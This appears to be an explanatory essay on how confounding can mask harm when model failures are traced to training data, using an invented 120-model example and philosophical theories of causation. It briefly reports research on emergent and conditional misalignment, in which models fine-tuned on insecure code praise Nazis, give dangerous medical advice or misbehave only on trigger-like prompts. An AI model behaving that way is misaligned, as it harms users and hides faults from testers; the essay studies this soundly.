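# Confounding and masking when model failures are attributed to training data

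## How a harmful training property can leave the failure rate unchanged

When a language model misbehaves, developers often look for the cause in its training data, with good reason, because a model gets its behaviour from training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes models that, after extra training on insecure code, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

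Comparing the failure rates of models trained with and without some suspect material can fail to reveal that the material is harmful. The material can make failures more frequent in every kind of model, yet the two groups can still fail equally often if the models trained on it are also more likely to have something that prevents the failure.

A training property, C, is a feature of the data or the training procedure that is present for some models and absent for others. The running example is insecure code in the training data. The failure, F, is the unwanted behaviour, and a model's failure rate is the share of test prompts on which the model shows it. A protective factor, P, is anything that lowers that rate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a strong protective factor. After insecure code had made a model misaligned,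 further training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests. In the same study, ordinary safety training weakened the misalignment that came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers, but made no meaningful difference when the model learned by imitating bad answers.

C and P both belong to the training recipe, which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything controllable that goes into training a model, from the architecture and the data to the random seeds. Ideally, an investigator would train the same recipe with and without C. That costs too much at the scale of current models, so researchers often use an observational comparison, in which they relate the recipes of existing models to their results. Because nobody has assigned C in such a comparison, the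 models that have it may also differ from the others in other ways. A factor that influences both whether a model has C and how often the model fails is a confounder.

### An example with 120 models

In this invented example, an investigator gathers 120 models, 60 with C and 60 without, and gives each the same 100 test prompts. A model with neither C nor P fails on 20% of the prompts. C raises that rate by 10 percentage points and P lowers it by 15.

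| | Failure rate with C | Failure rate without C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without P | 30% (10 models) | 20% (50 models) | +10 points |
| Models with P | 15% (50 models) | 5% (10 models) | +10 points |
| All models | 17.5% (60 models) | 17.5% (60 models) | 0 |

The bottom row comes from adding up the failures. Among the models with C, the 50 protected ones produce 750 failures and the 10 unprotected ones produce 300, for a total of 1,050 failures on 6,000 prompts. Among the models without C, the 10 protected ones produce 50 failures and the 50 unprotected ones produce 1,000, which is also 1,050 on 6,000. An investigator who has only the bottom row sees no sign of harm, yet insecure code raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points in both protected and unprotected models.

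C and P occur together here because laboratories reuse their training recipes. One laboratory collects code from the web with little filtering, so its data includes insecure examples, and it finishes every model with heavy safety training. Another trains on a small curated set and skips the safety stage. Of the 120 models, 100 have both factors or neither, and only 20 have just one. The recipe is the confounder because it determines whether a model has C and also affects the failure rate by determining whether the model gets P.

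Masking occurs when a training property causes failures, but the failure rate is the same or lower where the property is present. The philosopher Cartwright (1979) described the same problem in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, using the example of smokers who exercise so much that smoking looks harmless to the heart.

### The masking formula

How much P can hide depends on two quantities, the strength of the protection and its uneven spread. Let *b* be the failure rate of a model with neither factor, *c* the points that C adds and *p* the points that P removes. Let *s*₁ be the share of models with C that have P, and *s*₀ the share of models without C that have it. If the two effects simply add up, then:

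failure rate with C = *b* + *c* − *p* × *s*₁

failure rate without C = *b* − *p* × *s*₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the crude difference, the gap between the two groups with nothing held fixed:

**crude difference = *c* − *p* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)**

In words, it is the effect of C minus the protection from P times the gap in how common P is. For the 120 models, this is 10 − 15 × (50/60 − 10/60) = 10 − 15 × 2/3 = 0.

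The general version is the omitted-variable bias formula. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives it by fitting two regressions, one with the confounder and one without. The two estimates of the treatment's effect differ by the confounder's own effect times the difference in its average level between the treated and untreated groups, after adjusting for the other measured variables. This result is algebraic and needs no assumption about how the data arose. Researchers often use it informally to work out which way an estimate is likely to be wrong, which Strezhnev (2026) calls signing the bias in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*. In masking, P is more common where C is present and P lowers the failure rate, so leaving P out pulls the apparent effect of C downwards.

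The formula also limits how much masking is possible. Strezhnev traces this kind of reasoning to Cornfield and colleagues, who in 1959 considered whether some hidden trait, rather than smoking itself, could account for smokers' higher rate of lung cancer, and how closely that trait would need to go with each of the two. When the failure rate looks unchanged, an investigator can instead ask how strong a hidden protection would have to be to conceal a given harm. Since the gap in shares cannot exceed 1, the protection must be at least as large as the harm. A safety stage that lowers the failure rate by 8 points could shrink a 10-point effect but not cancel it. P also cannot prevent more failures than there are, so with a starting rate of 20% it can remove at most 20 points, and hiding a 10-point harm completely takes a gap of at least one half. An investigator who knows that safety training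 is roughly as common in one group as in the other can therefore rule out full masking by safety training, even without knowing how well it works.

Past the balance point, the apparent effect of C reverses. If 90% of the models with C have P, but only 10% of the models without C do, the first group fails at 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 30% = 16.5% and the second at 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%. Insecure code appears to lower the failure rate by 2 points, even though it raises the rate by 10 points in both protected and unprotected models.

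The effects of C and P need not simply add. Suppose P prevented every failure, with or without C. C would then add 10 points to the failure rate of unprotected models and nothing to that of protected ones. This is an interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor. The formula must then be modified so that the crude difference equals the average effect of C among the models that have it, minus the product of the same gap in shares and the protection that P gives to models *without* C. Complete masking also becomes easier. If a third of the models with C have P and none of the others do, both groups fail at exactly 20%.

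### Simpson's paradox

The pattern in the table is an instance of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses the name for any association between two variables that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subpopulations. According to Dai and Wang's *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), Karl Pearson described such effects in 1899 and George Udny Yule did so in 1903, before Edward Simpson published a paper on them in 1951, and Colin Blyth introduced the name in a 1972 article.

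*The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (Simpson, 1951) gives an example in which survival is higher with treatment among both men and women, but the overall survival rate is the same with or without it. Popular accounts more often describe a reversal, in which the overall trend is the opposite of the trend in every subgroup. In Simpson's example, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients survived, so both rates were 50%. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients survived against 4 of 7 untreated (about 62% against 57%), and among women, 12 of 27 survived against 2 of 5 (about 44% against 40%). The overall rates were equal because men survived more often than women, treated or not, and made up over half of the untreated group but only about a third of the treated group. Simpson thought it absurd to dismiss as worthless a treatment that helped both sexes.

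Simpson had arrived at this example by relabelling an earlier one in the same paper, in which the same 52 counts described a pack of cards that a baby had played with. The baby liked red cards and court cards best, and left some of the pack dirty. Among the dirty cards, the red ones were more often plain than the black ones, and the same was true among the clean cards. In the whole pack, colour and rank were unrelated. The whole pack gives the sensible answer here, because the dirt was a result of which cards the baby chose to handle. The same figures call for opposite readings in the two examples, so the table alone can't settle whether to believe the rows or the total without knowing how the figures came about. In the 120-model example, the rows are the right place to look because the laboratories' habits, not C, determine which models get P.

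The harm can disappear from the overall failure rate only if C and P are correlated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each overall rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and a harm present in every subgroup can vanish from the total only if the two averages use different weights. If half the models in each group had P, the groups would fail at 22.5% and 12.5%, and the full 10-point difference would be visible. The encyclopedia also cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman suggesting that reversals occur in at most about 3% of tables drawn at random. That figure offers little reassurance when comparing AI models, because laboratories do not choose their training recipes at random, and a shared recipe is the kind of thing that makes C and P correlated.

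Some authors use the term more loosely. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) separates paradoxes caused by imbalance, where a confounder is unevenly spread over the groups, from those caused by effects that differ between subgroups, where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others go against it. Masking in the 120 models comes entirely from imbalance, because C does the same damage in both rows. The paper's example of imbalance is a job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, although they earned more both among Black workers and among everyone else. Black workers had lower incomes to begin with and joined the programme more often, which hid the programme's benefit in the overall comparison.

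### Masking in seafood studies

Epidemiologists have found masking in real data. Seafood contains nutrients that help the developing brain and methylmercury, which can harm it, and a mother who eats more seafood tends to get more of both. *An Approach for Quantitatively Balancing Methylmercury Risk and Omega-3 Benefit* calls this negative confounding, because the two correlated factors push the outcome in opposite directions, and points out that it makes a study underestimate both the harm and the benefit.

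*Separation of Risks and Benefits of Seafood Intake* (Budtz-Jørgensen, Grandjean and Weihe, 2006) measured the size of this masking in 1,022 children born in the Faroe Islands in 1986 and 1987. The data included mercury levels from umbilical cord blood and the mothers' hair, the mothers' reports of how many fish dinners they ate each week, and tests of the children at ages 7 and 14. The estimated harm from mercury grew once the researchers adjusted for fish dinners. But the number of fish dinners is a crude measure of the protective nutrients a mother consumed, so adjusting for it leaves part of the masking in place. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis under several assumptions about the questionnaire's accuracy. When they assumed that a little under half of the variation in the answers reflected real differences in nutrient intake, the estimated harm to motor skills was twice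 the original figure, and the estimated effect on spatial skills changed from a slight benefit to a harm.

The evidence for the direction of the error is good, but the evidence for its size is weaker. The doubling depends on an assumed accuracy that nobody had measured, and the harm to spatial skills was not statistically significant under any assumption. The mixture was also milder than in many populations, because the Faroese got most of their mercury from whale meat, and mercury correlated only modestly with fish dinners. *Mercury exposure in the Norwegian Mother, Father, and Child Cohort Study* describes a continuing debate over whether mercury below the European safety limit harms children in ways that birth studies miss because fish also benefits the children.

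Seafood contains both mercury and nutrients, much as a developer's standard training recipe for AI models includes both insecure code and safety training. "Had safety training" is as rough a measure of P as "fish dinners per week" is of nutrient intake.

### The more familiar error

Most warnings about confounding concern the opposite mistake, in which two things occur together but neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who sleep in their clothes and wake with a headache. Drinking causes both, and the association disappears among people who drank the same amount. König and colleagues describe a version from AI research. Newer model families have newer architectures and need far less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but developers have also been choosing training data that looks more and more like the benchmark tasks.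 Because both changes happened over the same period, newer architectures would be associated with better scores even if they contributed nothing.

The same formula covers both errors. If C is harmless, *c* is zero. If the shares are also swapped, 10 of the 60 models with C have P, as do 50 of the 60 without C. The crude difference is then 0 − 15 × (10/60 − 50/60), or +10 points, which is as large as the real effect hidden in the original table. The group with C fails at 17.5% and the group without it at 7.5%. An investigator who compares only these rates will blame insecure code for a difference caused by a shortage of safety training.

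In practice, researchers are probably more likely to catch a false finding of harm than a masked harm, because they have little reason to investigate further when the difference is zero. If they see an apparent 10-point harm, they may look again, perhaps by retraining a model without the suspect data, which can expose the mistake.

### Other reasons for a flat result

A comparison can show no difference in failure rate for reasons other than masking. The simplest is that C does no harm. Under three others, C may be harmful even though the comparison did not detect it, and each needs a different remedy.

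The test may not measure the failure. Dubiński and colleagues found models that passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code in their training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates of misalignment also depend on the choice of judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. With a test that cannot detect the failure, the difference between models with and without C is near zero in each row of the table, not only in the total. Revealing the effect of C therefore requires a better test, because sorting the models by P will not show it.

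A harmful training property may leave the failure rate unchanged because there is too little bad data or because the models are too resistant to it. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples and found that broad misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect ones, so models trained with only a trace of bad data could show no difference for that reason alone. Model size also seems to matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that insecure code had almost no effect on the smallest of 13 models and the largest effect on one with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Thirteen models is a small sample, and the trend depends mostly on the few with more than 200 billion parameters; one 20-billion-parameter model even moved slightly the other way. Still, an investigator who sampled only small models would probably find no effect. The investigator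 would be right about those models but wrong to extend the result to larger models or larger shares of bad data.

Finally, there may be too few models to detect the effect. König and colleagues note that developers have fully documented only a small number of large training runs. Suppose failure rates vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 10 points, for reasons unrelated to C. With 6 models in each group, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 12 points either way, so a true effect of 10 points can easily go undetected. With 60 in each group, the margin falls below 4 points. The real margin is larger if the 120 models come from a dozen laboratories, because models built with the same laboratory's recipe tend to be similar and provide less information than the same number of independent models. Strezhnev studies designs of this kind, in which every member of a cluster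 shares the same treatment, and the margin of error has to account for the clustering.

With too few models, the range of plausible effects is wide enough to include both zero and +10, and more data will narrow it towards the true effect. Under masking, however, more data of the same kind will narrow it towards zero. If the investigator gathered 1,200 models from laboratories with the same habits, both groups would still fail 17.5% of the time, and the mistaken conclusion that insecure code is harmless would look better supported.

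## Must a cause raise the probability of its effect?

A good criterion for causation would count insecure code as a cause of failure in the 120 models, even though failures are equally common with and without it. Philosophers worked on such criteria from the 1950s to the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), they turned to probabilities partly because most causes aren't always followed by their effects. For example, "smoking causes lung cancer" seems to mean that smoking makes cancer more likely. It can't mean that cancer always follows smoking, because many smokers never get it.

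Pr(F | C) is the probability of failure given C. In the example, this is the failure rate among the models that have C, and Pr(F) is the failure rate among all 120 models.

### Suppes's two steps

The philosopher Patrick Suppes split the question in two. As Suppes (1984), in *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, defines it, C is a prima facie cause of F if it comes earlier and

Pr(F | C) > Pr(F)

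One of Suppes's examples is an old study of cholera inoculation in 818 people. Of the 279 who were inoculated, 276 escaped the disease (98.9%), compared with 749 of the whole 818 (about 92%). Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera.

A prima facie cause may still be spurious. Suppes calls it spurious if there is some way of dividing up the earlier circumstances so that, within every division K, C makes no further difference:

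Pr(F | C & K) = Pr(F | K)

Philosophers then say that K screens C off from F. Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* uses the stock example of a falling barometer. The falling barometer is a prima facie cause of the storm that follows, but the earlier atmospheric conditions screen it off from the storm. A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that is not spurious.

These definitions handle a false alarm well. Suppose insecure code is harmless, but the models that have it are less likely to have had safety training. Those models fail at a rate of 17.5%, compared with 12.5% for all 120 models, so C passes the first step. But when the models are divided by whether their laboratory's recipe called for P, protected models fail at 5% and unprotected ones at 20%, with or without C. The definitions therefore correctly classify C as spurious.

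Suppes's definitions fail at the first step when a harm is masked. In the original example the failure rate is 17.5% both with C and overall, so C is not a prima facie cause, and the theory rules out any factor that isn't one. Salmon makes this objection to the theory in general, arguing that it can't count a cause that lowers the probability of its effect as any kind of cause of it, whatever further facts are discovered.

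The problem is worse in the reversed example, where models without insecure code fail at 18.5%, against 17.5% overall, so the *absence* of insecure code is a prima facie cause of failure. Dividing these models by P reverses the association, but Suppes's definition of a spurious cause requires the association to vanish within each division. Taken literally, the definition therefore does not classify this cause as spurious on the basis of that division, although Suppes regarded Simpson's paradox as merely a way of showing that some prima facie causes are spurious.

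### Cartwright's test situations

Cartwright kept Suppes's idea that a cause should make its effect more frequent, but dropped the requirement that the increase appear in the whole population. In the example of smokers whose exercise hides the harm to their hearts, the harm reappears among people who exercise and among people who never do, because smoking can't be correlated with exercise within either group. Cartwright wrote that in every known counterexample to the idea that causes raise probabilities, the cause is correlated with some other factor that dominates it.

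The remedy is to compare like with like. On Cartwright's principle,

**C causes F if and only if Pr(F | C & K) > Pr(F | K) for every K**

where each K is a complete description of the other causal factors, stating for each one whether it is present or absent. With *n* other factors there are 2ⁿ such descriptions, which Cartwright calls test situations. Four conditions determine which factors K covers:

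- Every factor in K either causes or prevents F.
- C itself is not in K.
- K leaves out no other cause or preventive of F, with one exception.
- The exception is any factor that C itself brings about.

By construction, P is the only other factor in the 120 models, so there are two test situations. Among protected models, the failure rate is 13.3% overall and 15% with C. Among unprotected models, it is 21.7% overall and 30% with C. The rate is higher with C in both situations, so C counts as a cause. Most later authors compare models with C to models without it, which always leads to the same conclusion.

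The ban on irrelevant factors is less obvious than the need to include relevant ones. Cartwright explains it with the graduate school at Berkeley, which was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a larger share of them than of men. When statisticians looked at the 85 departments separately, most admitted women at about the same rate as men, or a slightly higher one. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. This is a defence because the choice of department affects the chance of rejection. Nobody would have accepted a similar defence if the gap had disappeared when the statisticians sorted applicants by their skill at roller skating, which doesn't affect admission.

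Suppes also points out that anyone who already has the data can invent an artificial category that makes a real cause look spurious. With 120 models and a long enough search, an investigator could surely find some irrelevant feature, perhaps the month of release, that happens to split them so that the effect of insecure code disappears.

The exception for factors that C brings about keeps the test from missing causes that work through those factors. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that smoking would then make no difference among people with the same amount of tar, so a test that held tar fixed would not identify smoking as a cause. Cartwright admitted that the exception is too broad, because it exempts a factor that C *can* cause even on occasions when something else produced it. This matters if laboratories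 sometimes add safety training because they have found insecure code in their data and sometimes add it out of habit. Hesslow's well-known case depends on the same exception. In it, contraceptive pills can cause blood clots but also prevent pregnancy, which is another cause of clots.

The principle is circular as a definition of "cause", since nobody can specify K without already knowing what else causes or prevents the failure. Cartwright acknowledges this and argues that no stronger connection between probabilities and causes is available. The principle is still informative because it limits which causal claims are consistent with a given set of statistics. An investigator who accepts the figures in the table, and accepts that P is the only other thing that affects failure, can't consistently deny that insecure code causes failures. Some sets of probabilities fit only one set of causal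 claims, but more often several fit. Two worlds could therefore have all the same statistics but different causal relations, much as Simpson's playing cards and patients shared the same 52 counts.

In practice, it is hard to know when K is complete. Suppes doubted that investigators ever know this outside a few experiments, and doubted that the idea of a causally uniform situation was well defined. Someone could always divide the Berkeley data again, for instance by looking only at borderline applicants. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, calculated that if 31 factors affect heart attacks, there are 2³¹ combinations, about two billion, which is of the same order as the human population. The average test situation would contain roughly one person, and many would contain nobody. With AI models, the problem arises with far fewer factors, because seven yes-or-no features of a training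 recipe already give 128 combinations, more than the number of models in the example.

### Causes that make their effects less likely

Some philosophers drew a more radical lesson from such cases, that a cause simply need not raise the probability of its effect. Cartwright attributes to Wesley Salmon an example with two pieces of radioactive material. Someone picks one at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. Polonium 214 decays quickly and produces a large number of clicks with probability 0.9. Uranium 238 decays slowly and does so with probability 0.1. Overall, the probability of a large number of clicks is

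½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

Uranium lowers the probability of many clicks from 0.5 to 0.1. Yet if the uranium is in place and the counter clicks many times, the uranium causes the clicks.

The original discussion in Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) is a little different. There, the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 describe two biased pennies, and the uranium and polonium atoms appear separately, with half-lives of 4.5 billion years and about 0.00016 seconds. Salmon was also writing about explanation, and claimed that one can explain why a toss came up heads by saying that the tails-biased penny was used, although this makes heads less probable than it was before.

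In the Geiger counter case, the cause tends to occur when a stronger cause is absent, whereas insecure code in the 120 models tends to occur with a factor that prevents the effect. Cartwright gives the same answer to both. Uranium appears to lower the probability of clicks only because polonium is absent whenever uranium is present. Adding uranium makes the counter click more, whether or not polonium is already there.

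Another of Cartwright's examples shows why the raw probabilities could not have settled the matter. A gardener chooses at random between a strong defoliant that kills 90% of poison oak plants and a weak one that kills 10%, and happens to spray with the strong one. A plant's chance of surviving is 0.1 with the strong spray and 0.5 overall, the same figures as for uranium and clicks. But nobody would say that the strong spray causes plants to survive. It makes survival less likely when the other causes of survival are held fixed, while uranium makes clicks more likely when the other sources of radiation are held fixed.

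The reply about uranium relies on Cartwright's two comparisons, but neither ever takes place, because exactly one of the two pieces is always in front of the counter. Cartwright allows for this by treating test situations as hypothetical populations, and physicists know enough about radiation to say what would happen in them. Researchers know less about the effects of training data. If every model trained on insecure code had safety training and no other model did, two cells of the table would be empty, and applying Cartwright's principle would require knowing how models that nobody had built would behave.

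A case in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* (Glynn 2011) has similar arithmetic and shows that "without the cause" can also be ambiguous. A patient recovers with probability 0.9 on a high dose of a drug, 0.4 on a low dose and 0.1 on none, and the doctor is equally likely to choose any of the three. The low dose lowers the chance of recovery from an average of 0.5 without it to 0.4. Yet it still seems to have helped a patient who took it and recovered, because the natural comparison is with no drug. Similarly, models trained without insecure code may have seen clean code, no code at all, or some other harmful data. An investigator who groups these together may find that insecure code lowers the failure rate merely because some of the alternatives are worse.

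### Every context, some contexts or the average

In the 120 models, C adds 10 points with or without P. In real data, the effect of a cause will often vary with the circumstances, and the theorists disagreed about what to say when it does.

Cartwright requires a rise in every test situation, a demand known as contextual unanimity. Ellery Eells required it too, but relative to a chosen population. In the scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Eells called C a positive cause if it raises the probability of F in every context, a negative cause if it lowers it in every context, neutral if it never changes it, and mixed otherwise. Brian Skyrms asked for less, namely a rise in at least one context and a fall in none. Dupré asked only for a rise on average:

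Σ Pr(F | C & K) × Pr(K) > Σ Pr(F | not-C & K) × Pr(K)

Here Σ sums over all the contexts, each weighted by how common it is in the population. Dupré describes this as comparing fair samples, in which the other causes are as frequent as they are in the population. Half of the 120 models have P, so a fair sample of the models with C could be the 10 unprotected ones and any 10 of the protected ones. When the models without C are sampled in the same way, the hidden 10-point difference reappears.

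All these criteria agree on the original example but disagree on two variants. The first is the earlier case in which P blocks every failure. In the second, insecure code harms unprotected models as before but lowers the failure rate of protected ones from 5% to 1%, perhaps because safety training works better on a model that has been trained on bad code.

| | Original example | P blocks every failure | C helps protected models |
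|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of C without P | +10 points | +10 points | +10 points |
| Effect of C with P | +10 points | 0 | −4 points |
| Crude difference | 0 | −11.7 points | −11.7 points |
| Rise in every context? | Yes | No | No |
| Rise in some, fall in none? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average effect over the 120 models | +10 points | +5 points | +3 points |

When P blocks every failure, unanimity awkwardly implies that insecure code is not a cause of failure. Insecure code sometimes raises the probability of failure and never lowers it, but there is one context in which it changes nothing. Eells would call it mixed. Cartwright amended the principle for cases in which the effect is certain to happen with or without the cause, but not for cases in which it is certain not to happen. Cartwright could better answer the problem by making the causal claim more specific. Swallowing acid alone can kill,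 and so can swallowing alkali alone, but swallowing both may do no harm. Cartwright treats these as three separate truths. Likewise, insecure code causes failures when there is no safety training, but not when there is.

That is accurate, but it makes the plain sentence "insecure code causes failures" false as soon as somebody invents a perfect safeguard. Skyrms's criterion avoids this. Sober and Papineau call it the more plausible version in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, and it seems the natural one for a harm that a safeguard can block.

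Skyrms's criterion is not met, however, if the cause lowers the probability of its effect in even one context, and Dupré objected to this. Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average, but lowers it in a few people with an unusual constitution. Under both unanimity and Skyrms's version, smoking would not cause lung cancer. Since nobody can rule out that such people exist, nobody would have good reason to believe that smoking causes lung cancer.

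Eells defended the theory against Dupré in *Probabilistic Causality*. By Dupré's account, part of the defence was that causal claims always concern some population. On this view, smoking prevents cancer among people with the unusual constitution, causes it among everyone else, and is mixed for the two groups combined. Dupré replied that people would then not know which population their claim is about until they had found every factor that matters. Controlled experiments would also lose most of their value, because they measure averages. If researchers retrained models with and without insecure code and found that the code added 3 failures per hundred prompts, a believer in unanimity could conclude only that the code harms some models.

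Eells also objected directly to using the average. If smoking protected people who exercise from heart attacks and endangered people who don't, whether smoking "causes" heart attacks would depend on how many people exercise. In the last column of the table, the average effect is zero when about 71% of models have P. If 80% had it, the average effect would be 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 points, and insecure code would count as preventing failure instead of causing it, although the code had not changed. Dupré accepted this consequence and saw nothing odd in it. With a different biochemistry, smoking might have protected everyone's heart, and people's habits can alter its effects just as their biochemistry can.

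Dupré's answer is reasonable, but an average depends on its weights, and the choice of weights can change the verdict. Dupré mentions that the philosopher Ronald Giere proposed matching the comparison group to the people who have the cause, instead of matching both groups to the whole population. Five-sixths of the models with insecure code are protected, so Giere's weights make the effect in the last column 10/6 − 4 × 5/6, or −1.7 points, where Dupré's give +3. Insecure code has on balance helped the models that have it, but would on balance harm a model drawn at random from the 120. An investigator who reports "the average effect" therefore has to specify which models the average covers.

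Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept" and Dupré defended it, but in practice the two sides were closer than this suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation* notes that Eells later used the difference between Dupré's two sums to measure how much a cause matters on average, and Sober and Papineau measure a cause's strength the same way. Cartwright, too, turned to a weighted average for decisions. A person deciding whether to smoke may not yet know whether they will exercise, so Cartwright judges a strategy by its expected result over the situations that could arise. A developer who has not yet settled on the safety training is in the same position when deciding whether to filter out insecure code.

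The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the dispute was mostly about how to use the word "cause". Dupré and Eells could accept every number in the table, and agree that insecure code makes a difference to failure, but still disagree about what to call it. Dupré's usage is closer to ordinary speech and to the logic of randomised trials, and Eells's gives more detail.

### Was probability raising a red herring?

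Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025), argues that these debates all arose because the theorists lacked an adequate account of confounding. As a result, they treated the search for an unbiased comparison as a search for circumstances that reveal the cause's true tendency to raise the probability of its effect. Eells, for example, argued that a rise on average was not enough, because the correlation might be spurious, and proposed unanimity as the solution. Weinberger replies that this confuses two separate problems, bias in the comparison and variation in the effect.

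The last column of the table shows the difference. The crude figure of −11.7 points is biased because P is more common among the models with C. Holding P fixed removes the bias and gives an effect of +10 points in one group and −4 in the other. These effects have opposite signs, but both are unbiased, and so is their average. Weinberger gives a similar case in which exercise cuts the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points for people with a family history of it and by 10 points for everyone else. If a quarter of the population has the family history, the average benefit is 12.5 points, and an unconfounded study can measure that average without recording anyone's family history.

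The newer theories that Weinberger favours draw causal assumptions as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. For the 120 models, the laboratory's habits influence both C and P, and P influences F. This connects C with F by a route that does not consist of C affecting F, and holding P fixed closes it. The reasoning nowhere assumes that C raises the failure rate. The same comparison would be right if C lowered it or did nothing, and the sign comes out of the data afterwards. (These theories usually express the result as the probability of failure under an intervention on C, written with a "do-operator".)

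The graph also eases the problem of endless factors. Cartwright's conditions require holding fixed everything else that affects failure, but to remove the bias, an investigator needs to hold fixed only enough factors to close the misleading routes. If model size affects the failure rate but is unrelated to whether a model has C, the investigator can leave it out and still get an unbiased average.

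Weinberger distinguishes two meanings of "confounder", which helps explain why masking is easy to overlook. In everyday usage, a confounder is a rival explanation. For example, graduates may earn more because their families were richer to begin with. On the graphical account, a confounder is anything that biases the measurement, in either direction. An investigator who uses the everyday meaning looks for confounders only when there is an excess of failures to explain, and there is no excess among the 120 models.

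On this approach, C is causally relevant to F if it changes the probability of F in at least one background that holds fixed the factors that would otherwise mislead. Insecure code meets this condition in all three columns. It would do so even if 71.4% of the models had P and the code's good and bad effects cancelled almost exactly.

A good defence of the older project is that people who say "C causes F" usually mean that C promotes F, which an arrow in a graph does not indicate. The arrow from insecure code to failure would be just as correct if insecure code prevented failures. Northcott (2009), in *Natural-born determinists*, observes that "smoking causes cancer" is a valuable scientific discovery even though smoking only makes cancer more likely, and regards probability raising as central to causal modelling and scientific practice. Weinberger concedes that "C causes E" implies promotion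 and that the early theorists were partly trying to explain such sentences, but thinks this can't explain why they put so much effort into classifying causes, since few of their disputes were about language.

Weinberger is persuasive on confounding, since an investigator can discover the masked harm in the 120 models without first deciding what "cause" means. But the direction of an effect is simple to read from the data only when it is the same in every context. When it differs, somebody still has to choose between Eells's "mixed" and Dupré's average before telling a developer that insecure code causes failures, and the developer will act on the answer. In the last column of the table, removing the code is good advice for a laboratory that skips safety training, but a laboratory that gives the training to every model would raise its failure rate from 1% to 5% by removing it.

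## What would happen if the training data were changed

A developer deciding whether to filter insecure code out of the training data needs to know how filtering would affect the failure rate. On interventionist theories of causation, the answer also determines whether the code causes failures. It does if changing the code, in a way that can affect failures only through the code, would change how often they occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the underlying idea, popular among scientists and statisticians, as treating causes as handles for changing their effects.

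### Setting a factor instead of observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes Pr(F | do(C)) for the probability of failure when somebody sets C, and Pr(F | C) for the probability when somebody merely observes C. The two differ in the 120 models because insecure code in a model's training data is also evidence that its laboratory gives heavy safety training. If an experimenter had put the code there, it would not be evidence of the laboratory's habits. Similarly, a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm unless someone has pushed the needle down by hand.

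In this notation, C causes F if

**Pr(F | do(C)) ≠ Pr(F | do(not-C))**

As with Weinberger's approach, an investigator need not know the direction of the effect beforehand.

It isn't enough for somebody to change C deliberately. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The encyclopedia objects that an experimenter could watch the atmospheric pressure and freely choose to set the barometer to match it. The needle would then still go with the storm without causing it. James Woodward, another philosopher, therefore defined an intervention by four conditions that do not mention freedom. For the deletion of insecure code, they are roughly these:

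- The deletion alone determines whether the model has the code, overriding the laboratory's habits.
- The deletion does not affect failures by a route that bypasses the code. If it also makes the dataset much smaller, and smaller datasets lead to more failures, it breaks this condition.
- Nothing that affects failures by another route prompts the deletion. A laboratory that removes the code only from models meant for hospitals, and also trains those models more cautiously, breaks this one.
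- Other causes of failure stay as they were, except any that lie on the route from the code to the failure.

These conditions use causal language, so they can't define causation in terms of something simpler. According to the encyclopedia, this circularity is harmless because an investigator can judge whether a deletion meets the conditions without knowing whether the code affects failures, which the experiment tests. The investigator does need to know how the deletion relates to the *other* causes of failure.

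Philosophers also disagree about whether the intervention has to be possible. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's gravitational pull without also disturbing the tides in some other way, but we can still use Newton's theory to predict how the tides would respond if only the pull changed. This difficulty rarely arises with training data, because a laboratory can delete files and retrain the model. When it doesn't, the reason is usually cost.

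### Two outcomes for every model

Statisticians often express the same idea through potential outcomes. Each model has two potential failure rates, one with insecure code in its training data and one without, and an investigator sees only one of them. For the 120 models, the investigator can work out the unseen rate because P is the only other factor that affects the failure rate.

| | Failure rate with C | Failure rate without C | Effect of C |
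|---|---|---|---|
| 60 models that have C | 17.5% (observed) | 7.5% | +10 points |
| 60 models that lack C | 27.5% | 17.5% (observed) | +10 points |
| All 120 models | 22.5% | 12.5% | +10 points |

Of the 60 models trained on insecure code, 50 have also had safety training. Without the code, those 50 would fail on 5% of prompts and the other 10 on 20%, which averages 7.5%. By the same calculation, the models trained without the code, most of which have had no safety training, would fail on an average of 27.5% of prompts if the code were added.

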